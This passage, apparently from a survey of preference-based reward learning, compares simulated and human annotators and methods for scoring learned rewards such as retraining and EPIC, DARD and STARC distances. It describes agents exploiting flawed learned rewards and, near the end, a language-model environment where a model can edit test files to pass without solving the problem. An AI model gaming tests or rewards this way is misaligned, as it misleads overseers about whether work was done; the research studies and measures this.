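| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

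They attribute these failures to causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon forward coincided with getting closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward moving forward, and the trained robot kept going until the spoon was behind the person's head.

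Extra features made this worse. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on distance and effort, but the model also received the arm's joint speeds, which happened to be slightly higher in good clips, so the robot learned to spin. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved its performance. In the scratching task, success requires touching the right spot, moving far enough between touches and not pressing too hard. The model learned this only after the researchers added a feature that directly indicated a successful scratch.

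The results are averages of only three runs, and a method that keeps collecting labels would probably do better, since annotators could mark down the spinning once it appeared. Still, the results show why testbed designers should check what the reward model receives. If the inputs leave out something the reward needs, a bad score is weak evidence against the learning method. If they include a feature that directly indicates success, the task may become much easier than the real one.

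### Why researchers use these rewards anyway

A sparse reward is often the most accurate statement of the goal. There is little ambiguity about whether a drawer is closed, for example, and an agent can't earn the reward for closing it by doing something that only looks like progress. Dense rewards can go wrong in more ways, as with the driving reward that scored a crash higher than staying parked.

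Lee and colleagues chose dense rewards for their benchmark because sparse rewards bring in exploration problems, which would make it harder to tell how well a method learns from preferences. They leave sparse rewards to future work. Using dense rewards is reasonable for comparing reward-learning methods, but it reveals little about how the methods perform on tasks in which progress is hard to recognise.

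The artificial terms are also useful. A survival bonus gives an untrained robot something to learn before it can walk, and an effort penalty discourages movements that would damage a real machine. When people provide the labels, researchers can leave the effort penalty out of the learned reward and add it back as a known term while training the agent, so that nobody has to judge effort from a video.

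### Labelling with a dense reward and scoring by success

A common compromise uses one rule for the labels and another for the score. Lee and colleagues did this for their two Meta-world tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They had simulated annotators compare clips using the dense reward, then scored the trained arm by its success rate, as Meta-world defines success. This gives informative labels and a score that is easy to understand.

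The compromise can hide a flaw in the dense reward. Suppose a reward pays up to 1 point per step for being close to a button, plus 10 points for pressing it. Over 500 steps, an arm that hovers next to the button and earns 0.95 points per step gets 475 points. An arm that approaches more slowly, averages 0.9 points per step and presses the button gets 460. A method that learned this reward perfectly could produce the hovering arm and get a success rate of zero. To detect this, researchers should also train an agent directly on the dense reward and measure its success rate.

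Success rates also leave out most of what the labels were based on, such as whether a movement was smooth or violent, or whether the arm almost closed the drawer or never moved. Ranking agents by success rate can give a different order from ranking them by true return. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, increasing the number of labels from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 4% to 10% but lowered the average true return from −13 to −43. Both success rates are very low and come from three runs, so the improvement may be chance, but the success rates alone would not have shown that the return got much worse.

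Researchers who use dense labels also assume that annotators will recognise progress and judge it roughly as the designer's formula does. A good result doesn't show that the method would work if annotators couldn't do this. Researchers can estimate how much the result depends on this assumption by training one set of agents on labels from the dense reward and another on labels from success alone, with the same clips and the same number of labels, and comparing their success rates.

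## Can simulated annotators stand in for people?

Most experiments described so far used labels from a program. A method may look better with these labels than with human ones. Researchers can make the program make mistakes on purpose, but that only helps if its mistakes resemble people's and the methods that do best with its labels also do best with human labels.

### How B-Pref's annotator works

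B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, has an annotator with adjustable flaws. Given two clips, it goes through four steps:

1. If both returns are below a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the returns differ by less than an equal threshold, it marks the clips as equal.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with better odds for the better clip.
4. It then reverses its answer with probability ε, the error rate.

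The odds in the third step come from an extended Bradley–Terry model. For a clip of H steps with reward r_t at step t, let S be the sum of γ^(H−t) r_t over all steps. The program prefers clip A to clip B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β S(A)) / (exp(β S(A)) + exp(β S(B))).

The rationality constant β controls how reliably the program picks the better clip. Without discounting, if two clips differ by 1 point, it picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The discount γ makes the program give earlier steps less weight, like a person who mostly remembers the end of a video. (Ordinary discounting in reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight.) At γ = 0.9, a step ten steps before the end counts for 35% as much as the last one. In a 50-step clip, the first 25 steps together carry 7% of the weight.

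Both thresholds follow the formula given earlier for marking clips as equal, so they rise as the agent improves.

Lee and colleagues test six versions of the annotator. The table shows how each would respond to an invented pair of clips if the thresholds are 3 points. Clip A earns 0.8 points per step in its first half and 0.4 in its second, for a return of 30. Clip B earns 0.4 points per step in its first half and 0.72 in its second, for a return of 28.

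| Version | Flaw | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | none | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | A, with 88% probability |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A, with 90% probability |
| Skip | discards pairs of poor clips | A |
| Equal | treats close pairs as ties | equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

Each simulated annotator has only one flaw, which makes it easy to separate the flaws' effects. Real people presumably have several flaws at once, which researchers can imitate by combining the settings.

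### What the flaws did to learning

Lee and colleagues used four tasks. In two, Walker and Quadruped, simulated robots with two and four legs, respectively, have to walk. In the other two, a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. The walking agents learned from up to 2,000 labels and the arms from 10,000 or more.

They compared two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before it receives any labels, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. It also recalculates the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most of the tests.

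Wrong labels hurt learning the most. Both methods learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal annotators, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues tried a common remedy, softening the labels so that the reward model treated each one as 95% likely to be right. It helped only marginally when they tested it on Walker with 500 labels from Mistake.

Skip and Equal worked better than Oracle's perfect labels on Quadruped, the harder walking task. A likely reason is that Oracle gives the same label to a win by 0.1 points as to a win by 40. To fit the label for the narrow win, the reward model may have to overestimate a trivial difference.

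These results help identify fragile methods, since a method that fails when a program reverses one label in ten will probably struggle with people too. But coping with these flaws doesn't guarantee success with people, whose labels may differ from the known reward in other ways.

### Random errors and consistent ones

An error rate of 10% is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues measured for their contractors. But Mistake is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one, which seems unlike a person. Stoc is more realistic in this respect, because most of its errors are on close pairs.

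Stoc's weakness is that its error rate depends on the units of the reward. With β = 1, if two clips differ by 1 point, Stoc picks the worse one 27% of the time. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the clips differ by 10 points and Stoc picks the worse one about 0.005% of the time, even though the task and the best behaviour are the same. Two testbeds that both use β = 1 can therefore have very different amounts of noise. Researchers should report the share of wrong labels as well as β.

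A bigger problem is that random errors tend to cancel out. If an annotator reverses 10% of its answers at random, the majority of 11 independent answers to one pair is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. More labels don't fix a consistent preference, such as the Atari annotators' preference for hitting the ball over scoring, and only make the reward model more confident about the wrong goal.

Of the flaws B-Pref gives its simulated annotators, only short-sightedness consistently favours one kind of clip over another. Even a short-sighted annotator judges a clip only by the rewards collected during it.

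### People look at where a clip leads

The regret model of Knox and colleagues describes a consistent difference between people and simulated annotators. It scores a clip by how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best available behaviour. This can reverse a label, as it does for one pair of clips from their delivery game.

The game takes place on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the run. Each earlier move loses 1 point on white road or 2 on brick. A coin on the cell adds a point, and a roadblock subtracts one.

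Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination, and the only route begins with three brick cells. All the other road is white, with no coins or roadblocks. In clip A, the van drives three cells the wrong way on white road. In clip B, it drives over the three brick cells towards its destination. The best possible return from the starting cell is 38, which is 50 for arriving, minus 6 for the brick and 6 for six white cells.

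| | Return of the clip | Best return still available | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip A (wrong way) | −3 | 35 | 38 − (−3 + 35) = 6 |
| Clip B (towards the destination) | −6 | 44 | 38 − (−6 + 44) = 0 |

With β = 1, an annotator who adds up rewards picks A 95% of the time, while one who judges by regret picks B more than 99% of the time. None of B-Pref's six simulated annotators would usually pick B. The Myopic one gives more weight to the end of the clip, but brick has a lower reward than white road there too.

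In a more dramatic example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. Another car scrapes a wall and gets away. The first car has the higher return because it hasn't lost any reward yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

The researchers found that regret predicted participants' choices better. They also grouped pairs of clips by their difference in summed reward. Within each group, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. An annotator who only added up rewards would not show this tendency.

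How much this matters depends on the number of labels. Knox and colleagues split their human labels into batches and learned a reward from each, once assuming that people judge by summed reward and once assuming that they judge by regret. With about 180 labels or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 91 labels, the regret assumption did so more often. Summed reward had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, assuming summed reward led to worse driving than random moves.

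People who judge by regret may also give more information than a program that adds up rewards. Suppose each move on the grid earned a point instead of costing one. The van should then avoid its destination and drive around forever. The program would still give the same labels to clips of equal length that don't reach the end of a run, because the differences between their total rewards wouldn't change. Labels based on regret would change, because different moves would be best. Knox and colleagues simulated both types of annotator on 100 random delivery maps and used each type's labels to train a learner that assumed that type of labeling. The learner trained on regret labels did better with every number of labels.

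A simulated annotator could judge by regret, but it would need to know the best available return. In a small grid, a program can calculate this exactly. For a simulated robot, researchers would have to estimate it, for example from an agent trained on the true reward, and errors in the estimate would end up in the labels. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is plausible for a van on a small map but less so for a robot with many joints.

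The alternative is to change how people label, by training them or showing them numbers on screen, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried. This brings people's labels closer to a simulated annotator's, but makes them weaker evidence of what untrained people would do.

### Do the same methods win?

For someone choosing between methods, a poor imitation of people is acceptable if it puts the methods in the right order. The most detailed test of this comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared three reward models on human and simulated labels:

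- an ordinary network, which rates each step from the current situation and action alone
- an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps
- their own Preference Transformer, which uses earlier steps and also learns how much each moment in a clip counts

All the agents learned from recorded behaviour. The table shows average scores over four datasets per group, with eight training runs on each. For the arm tasks, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

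| Tasks | Labels | Ordinary network | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | simulated | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| | human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | simulated | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| | human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | simulated | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| | human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The two simpler reward models did worse with human labels than with simulated ones in every group of tasks. In the maze and arm tasks, the methods ranked in the same order with both kinds of labels. In the walking and hopping tasks, the LSTM came first with simulated labels, but the Preference Transformer came first with human labels.

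This reversal is weaker than it looks, because it depends on one dataset for the one-legged Hopper robot. On that dataset, the LSTM scored 86 to the Preference Transformer's 39 with simulated labels, but 39 to its 69 with human labels. On the other three datasets combined, the Preference Transformer scored higher with both kinds of labels. The Hopper scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points across eight runs even when agents trained on the true reward.

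Switching from simulated to human labels changed the size of the advantage more than the ranking of the models. In the walking and hopping group, the Preference Transformer beat the ordinary network by less than 1 point with simulated labels and by 21 with human ones. Someone with only the simulated results could reasonably have decided the more complicated model wasn't worth the trouble. But most of the 21 points come from a second Hopper dataset, where the ordinary network's score fell from 63 with simulated labels to 12 with human ones.

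### Why the labels disagreed

Kim and colleagues found that human and simulated labels often disagreed in all their tasks. In one pair of maze clips, the simulated annotator preferred a robot that was nearer the goal but had flipped over, while the human preferred the one still upright.

Some of this disagreement came from the instructions, which told annotators to mark down a maze robot that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. For Hopper, annotators had to mark down unsteady landings even if the robot had travelled further. These instructions probably describe what people want better than the official reward does. But the agents' scores came from the official reward or success measure, so an agent could lose points for behaving in the way annotators were told to favour.

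Ties may explain some of the disagreement in the maze (AntMaze). Its reward is zero except near the goal, so many pairs of clips should be exact ties. Kim and colleagues' simulated annotator picks the clip with the higher total reward, and they give no rule for ties. Their example of the flipped robot is also puzzling, because this reward can't favour the nearer of two robots when both are far from the goal.

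However, ties can't be the whole explanation. Disagreement was also high in the walking and hopping tasks, where the reward varies at almost every step and exact ties should be rare. If ties had badly damaged the simulated labels in the maze, agents should also have done worse with them than with human labels, but on average all three reward models did at least as well with the simulated labels.

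AntMaze has a more serious problem, described in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. The recorded data are based on a randomly chosen goal for each episode, but a bug in the environment gives every test episode the same goal. According to the data, an agent should search all the possible locations, even though the best strategy in the test is to go straight to one. When the researchers fixed the bug, the average score of one standard algorithm trained on the true reward fell from about 61 to 7. The maze results are therefore poor evidence about either kind of label.

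### Other comparisons with human labels

The same paper introduces DPPO, which uses no reward model and instead trains the agent directly to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. The researchers compared it with the Preference Transformer paired with IQL or CQL, two algorithms for learning from recorded data. With human labels on six walking, running and hopping datasets, DPPO had an average score of 79, compared with 68 for the Preference Transformer with IQL and 62 with CQL.

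DPPO also had the best average with simulated labels. The IQL combination did about as well as it had with human labels, but the CQL combination did much worse. Kim and colleagues' simpler reward models had instead done better with simulated labels, so researchers can't correct for simulated labels by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Results can differ more between laboratories than between human and simulated labels. Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer scored 85 on one Hopper dataset with IQL and 500 human labels. With simulated labels, it scored 94. The DPPO researchers repeated the experiment with the same human labels, the original code for the reward model and the same type of algorithm, and got 60.

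This is also the dataset on which Luu and colleagues abandoned simulated labels, yet all three of Kim and colleagues' reward models scored between 63 and 94 on it with simulated labels. Implementation details evidently matter a great deal, so a single paper's result on this dataset shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

Luu and colleagues' results also show how easy it is to confuse the effect of the labels with other effects. They kept simulated labels for three similar datasets. DPPO beat an ordinary reward model by 59 to 37 on the dataset with human labels, but lost by 58 to 75 on average on the three with simulated labels. Because the datasets differed as well as the labels, this comparison can't show whether DPPO is better suited to people. A fair test would use both kinds of label on the same pairs of clips.

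Their own method, VOTP, uses a network trained on videos to extend a few labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. It did better than the ordinary reward model in simulation and on a real robot arm, where a person supplied five or ten labels per task. The arm lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts with VOTP and 5 of 10 without it, and opened a drawer in 7 of 10 with VOTP and 5 of 10 without it. The differences on the robot arm are small enough that they could easily be luck.

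Labels from a crowd may be even harder to learn from. Zhou and Biyik compared their method for choosing questions and learning a reward with four others. With simulated labels, their method predicted unseen preferences at least as well as the others. When they switched to crowd-sourced human labels, none of the five predicted preferences well. They attribute this to differences in preferences between annotators, which their method isn't designed to handle.

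Another possible reason is that the program in the simulated tests drew its answers from the Bradley–Terry model, which the reward models also assumed. The methods therefore only had to cope with a shortage of data. With real people, the assumption itself may be wrong. The annotator flaws that B-Pref simulates don't include disagreement between annotators, but researchers could simulate it by giving several programs different reward functions and mixing their labels.

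### Human labels aren't all alike

"Human labels" can come from very different people. Kim and colleagues labelled the clips in their experiments themselves, arguing that control tasks need experts and that crowd workers' labels can be noisy. The DPPO researchers reused many of these labels and did their own labelling for a running robot.

Every reward model got the same labels, so the researchers couldn't directly favour one. But Kim and colleagues designed the Preference Transformer on the theory that people pay special attention to important moments and consider what happened earlier. Researchers who believe this may unintentionally label clips that way, which would help a model built on the theory. They also knew the official reward. For instance, their instructions for Hopper mention energy use, which the reward penalises but which is hard to see in a three-second clip. Knowing the reward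 could make their labels agree with the program's more than a stranger's would.

Knox and colleagues recruited crowd workers and kept only those who understood the game's rewards. This suited their purpose, but their results therefore leave out disagreement about the goal.

The most extreme case is a study that shows annotators each clip's return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results suggest that people will then move towards picking the clip with the higher return. A good result in such a study is only slightly better evidence than a good result with simulated annotators.

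### Which comparisons a simulated annotator supports

Simulated labels are most useful for comparing methods that use the labels in the same way but differ elsewhere, such as two algorithms that train agents on the same learned reward. In the DPPO experiments, IQL beat CQL with both human and simulated labels when the Preference Transformer supplied the reward, but the gap was much larger with simulated labels. This suggests that simulated labels are more reliable for ranking methods than for measuring how much they differ. If the gap is only a few points, even the ranking is doubtful.

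Simulated labels also work well for testing how a method copes with a particular kind of error. Researchers can set the error rate exactly, which they can't do with human annotators, and repeat the experiment many times to find the rate at which performance collapses.

Using simulated annotators to compare ways of choosing which pairs to label is riskier. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues got the best results by asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, even though the Equal annotator marked more of these pairs as ties. A perfect annotator labels close pairs as quickly and accurately as obvious ones, but a person probably takes longer over them and makes more mistakes, which could cancel the benefit. Such comparisons should at least use an annotator that errs more on close pairs, like Stoc.

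Testing which model of human judgement is right takes human labels, because whoever programs a simulated annotator has already chosen a model. If the program adds up rewards, a reward model that assumes summed reward has an unfair advantage. Researchers can measure this advantage by training a learner that assumes summed reward on labels based on regret, and vice versa. A method that does well on both kinds of label is a safer choice than one that does best only on labels that match its assumption.

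Simulated annotators also can't be used to determine how many human labels a task will need. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a human label was less useful than a simulated one in some tasks and more useful in others. Anyone who claims that a method needs only ten labels should therefore say whether people or a program provided them.

Leaving people out entirely is hard to justify for methods that learn from recorded behaviour. Kim and colleagues needed at most ten minutes of human time for most of their datasets and one to two hours for the others. The clips don't change during training, so the same labels can be used for every method and every repeat. Methods that collect labels while the agent learns need new ones for each run. Researchers could develop a method with simulated labels, then have people label the same pairs and check whether the best two or three methods still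 rank in the same order.

Researchers should use more than one annotator for this check. Kim and colleagues repeated their training eight times on the same labels, so the spread of their results reflects only how much training varies, not how much annotators differ. If a second person labels the same pairs and a different method wins, the first result depended partly on the annotator.

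## How should a learned reward be scored?

Researchers usually score a learned reward by the true return of the agent trained alongside it, regardless of who supplies the labels. This measures the agent well but is an incomplete measure of the reward model. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes how it can make a good reward model look bad or a bad one look good.

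A good reward model can get a low score because the training algorithm fails to maximise its reward. A bad one can also get a high score. Suppose an agent can reach three places, and a person likes A best, B second and C least. A reward model that has learned the order A, C, B still sends the agent to A, so the agent gets a perfect score. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent will go to C instead of B.

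The usual training loop makes inflated scores more likely. Annotators mostly label clips of the agent's behavior, so they correct the reward model mainly in the situations that this agent visits, and the score covers those same situations.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that an agent's good behaviour shows only that the method can train a policy from preferences, not that it has learned a reward. That is enough for someone who will use the agent in the same environment and discard the reward model, but not for someone who wants to train a stronger agent on the same reward later or use the reward elsewhere.

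### Training a new agent on the finished reward

A direct way to check a learned reward is to stop updating the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues did this in all nine of their Atari games, using the reward model from the best run in each. None of the new agents did significantly better than the original agents, even though having the finished reward from the start should have made their job easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse.

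In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The agents were very good at maximising the reward they received, so the training algorithm did not cause the failure. They had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly.

The original agents could have found the same loopholes, but annotators would then have seen the behaviour in new clips and marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind during normal training, especially with noisy labels. The drops lasted only when the reward model was frozen. They conclude that continued feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari. A good score from normal training therefore partly reflects these corrections, which a later user of the reward model won't have.

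McKinney and colleagues studied retraining more systematically. Their main environment was the seals version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. In each run, a simulated annotator labelled 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. They varied the first agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of labels fixed. They did ten runs at each setting and trained five new agents on each finished reward model, for a total of 50 new agents per setting.

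When the first agent trained longer, it ran better but the new agents ran worse. A researcher who chose between these settings by the usual score would have picked the reward models that were worst for training new agents.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of labelled clips is the reason. In an example run with 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, while those from a run with 1 million steps ranged from bad to good. A new agent starts with random movements, so a reward model trained on few clips of bad or mediocre running may guide it poorly.

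If this is right, the HalfCheetah failures may differ from the Atari ones. A reward model could rate good running highest and still be useless for training an agent from scratch. Researchers can tell the two failures apart by also reporting each agent's predicted return under the reward model. If the new agent has a higher predicted return than the first agent but a lower true return, the reward model ranks the two agents wrongly. If both returns are lower, the new agent has failed to find behaviour that the reward model rates highly, and the model may still rate the best behaviour highest.

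McKinney and colleagues' second environment gives clearer evidence. It is a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent should stay inside. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so a weak training algorithm can't explain the failures. Across 20 runs with a single network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the reward model was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first agent. The first agents did about equally well with either reward model, so their scores didn't reveal this difference.

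The first agents rarely went outside, so the labels barely constrained the predicted rewards there, and some outside cells got very high values by accident. Averaging the predictions of several networks makes this rarer. Suppose staying inside is worth 10 points, and each of 200 outside cells gets an independent random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The chance that at least one exceeds 10 is about 71%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 1.8, and the chance falls to about 2 in a million. Real networks give neighbouring cells similar values, so averaging helps less than this example suggests.

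The problem also affects methods that learn from demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which, like GAIL, trains an agent and a second network together on recordings of an expert. In a simulated maze, the agents trained alongside the AIRL rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

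### Testing in a changed environment

Retraining in the same environment may still miss errors about situations that neither agent reaches. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested for these errors in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* by moving the agent's starting point. Their agent moves around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap towards the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner during training, but in the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap.

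A simulated user labelled individual steps as good, unsafe or neutral. Two of the methods collected steps to label by acting in the training environment, one pursuing the reward learned so far and the other moving at random. In the test, their agents never reached the goal and ended up in the trap 75% of the time. Their reward models didn't recognise any unsafe positions.

In ReQueST, Reddy and colleagues' method, the user evaluates imaginary behaviour generated by a model of the environment. Some of this behaviour has an especially high predicted reward, which lets the user catch reward hacking before any agent tries it. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position, and its agents never entered the trap.

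The researchers designed this test so that methods limited to real behaviour in the training environment should fail. A method can't learn about a trap that its clips never show, however well it fits the labels. The result is evidence about which behaviour to label, but only weak evidence about how well each method learns from its labels. Reddy and colleagues also found an advantage for ReQueST in a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing. The other methods' queries rarely showed the car leaving the road, so missing behaviour can matter even when the environment doesn't change.

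A learned reward can also pass such a test. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze, and agents trained in the original maze ran straight into it. New agents trained in the changed maze scored −5.0 on average with a reward learned from preferences in the original maze, and −6.6 with the true reward. The learned reward therefore transferred to the changed maze, even though the old agents' policies did not. Researchers should test a reward model by training new agents in the changed environment, not just by moving the old agents there.

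### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers can also compare the learned reward with the true one directly, without training an agent. They can't just subtract one from the other, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping (the reward for changes in a potential described earlier) changes the numbers but not what an agent should do.

A learned reward might equal the true one except for a shaping term, with a discount of 0.9 and a potential of 10 in a side room and 0 elsewhere. The shaping term adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points for entering the room, subtracts 1 point for each step spent inside, and subtracts 10 for leaving. After discounting, these points cancel out over a whole run, so the shaping term does not change the best behaviour.

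Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping before comparing. For a step from situation s to s′ with action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for steps out of s′) − (average reward for steps out of s) − constant.

EPIC takes the averages over randomly drawn actions and destinations, and the constant is γ times the average reward over all such steps. In the example, if random destinations are almost never the side room, a step out of it has an average shaping reward of about −10. The 9 points for entering therefore become about 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

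The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward in the maze, and the true returns of new agents trained on that reward. One column of distances uses steps from random behaviour, and the other uses steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

| Reward | Distance (random) | Distance (mixture) | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
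| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, first version | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, second version | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a small distance from the true reward also led to good returns in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward by hand to have a misleadingly small distance. It matches the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage has a smaller distance than any learned reward, although agents trained on it fail. Computing a distance doesn't require training an agent, but the result depends on coverage as much as the other scores do.

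Gleave and colleagues also prove that EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by maximising the learned reward. At a discount of 0.99, the limit is the distance multiplied by at least 1,600 and by a measure of the reward's size. This is reassuring when the distance is exactly zero, but at a distance of 0.05 the limit is too loose to be very informative.

### Impossible steps and noisy estimates

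EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen, such as a robot jumping across a room in an instant. Reward models aren't trained on such steps, so their predictions for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes DARD, which uses a model of the environment to average over steps that are possible or nearly possible.

The two distances, EPIC and DARD, were compared on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to reach a target. Agents trained on a reward learned from true reward values had an average return of 82, compared with 33 for those trained on a reward learned from preferences. With steps from random behaviour, EPIC rated the preference reward as slightly closer to the truth (0.165 against 0.182). DARD correctly rated it as further away (0.064 against 0.050), but the small gap doesn't reflect how much the agents'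 returns differed. DARD also works badly where neighbouring steps have almost identical rewards, as in many robot tasks with short time steps, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the distance is small, switching to a policy the learned reward prefers can lower the true return by only a small share of the gap between the best and worst true returns. If the distance is large, at least one such switch lowers it by a large share of that gap.

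Unlike EPIC, STARC also treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only in how they reward an action's possible outcomes and have the same expected value. For example, if an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 are equivalent to 5 and 5. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the return actually lost was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

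These advantages are harder to get in larger environments, where STARC distances have to be estimated. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, though the true distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a reversed one. The order is right, but a researcher with a single learned reward couldn't tell from an estimate of 0.90 that its true distance was 0.

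Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that STARC's most accurate versions need an estimate of future returns from every situation, which can take nearly as much computation as training an agent. EPIC and DARD need less computation but are unreliable when the sample covers few of the steps they average over. In a 10-by-10 grid, EPIC's averages involve at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but fewer than 400 of these are possible for an agent that moves one square at a time. Their own distance, SRRD, is less affected by missing steps.

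### Distance zero, wrong labels

All these distances ignore shaping, even though shaping can change the ranking of clips, as in the earlier example of the robot and its goal. We can return to the side room and consider two clips of one step each.

| Clip | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: pick up a coin in the main room | 2 | 2 |
| B: walk into the empty side room | 0 | 9 |

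Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who follows the true reward prefers A 88% of the time, but the learned reward predicts that they will prefer B 99.9% of the time. Yet the learned reward's distance from the true reward is zero under EPIC, DARD and STARC, and an agent that maximises it will also maximise the true reward.

Whether this error matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that each use of a reward tolerates only some changes to it. Someone training an agent can ignore the side room, but it matters to someone who wants to predict annotators' choices or use the reward model as a simulated annotator. They should check the model on unseen clip comparisons, for example with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

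A distance can also rise without any visible harm. In a simple 10-by-10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that EPIC distances grew once the first agent had trained for more than 400,000 steps, but new agents did no worse. A distance is most useful for screening many reward models with little compute, but retraining is still necessary for the few that matter.

### Environments that make reward hacking visible

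These tests are informative only if a bad reward model can fail in the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem that applies when an agent can choose from a sufficiently rich range of policies. If no change of policy raises one reward while lowering another, the two rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them rates every policy the same. In theory, therefore, almost any error in a learned reward can be exploited by some policy. For a finite set of policies, however, some imperfect rewards can't be exploited, and a real agent may never find the policy that exploits an error. A good testbed therefore needs places that agents can reach but that labelled clips seldom show, like the outside half of McKinney and colleagues' grid.

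Researchers also have to recognise reward hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a definition that compares an agent with a reference policy. The imperfect reward, or proxy, must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if maximising the proxy produces a lower true return than the reference policy's. In a retraining test, the first agent is a natural reference.

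Several recent environments for language models pair a proxy reward with a known true reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The proxy reward is 1 if a test program returns "True", and the true reward is 1 only if the expression is correct and uses the right numbers. The model can edit the files that contain the numbers and the test, so it can pass without solving the problem. Any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as hacking. According to the paper, ordinary mathematics problems are unsuitable for this purpose because matching the right answer is nearly the same as the real goal, which leaves nothing to exploit.

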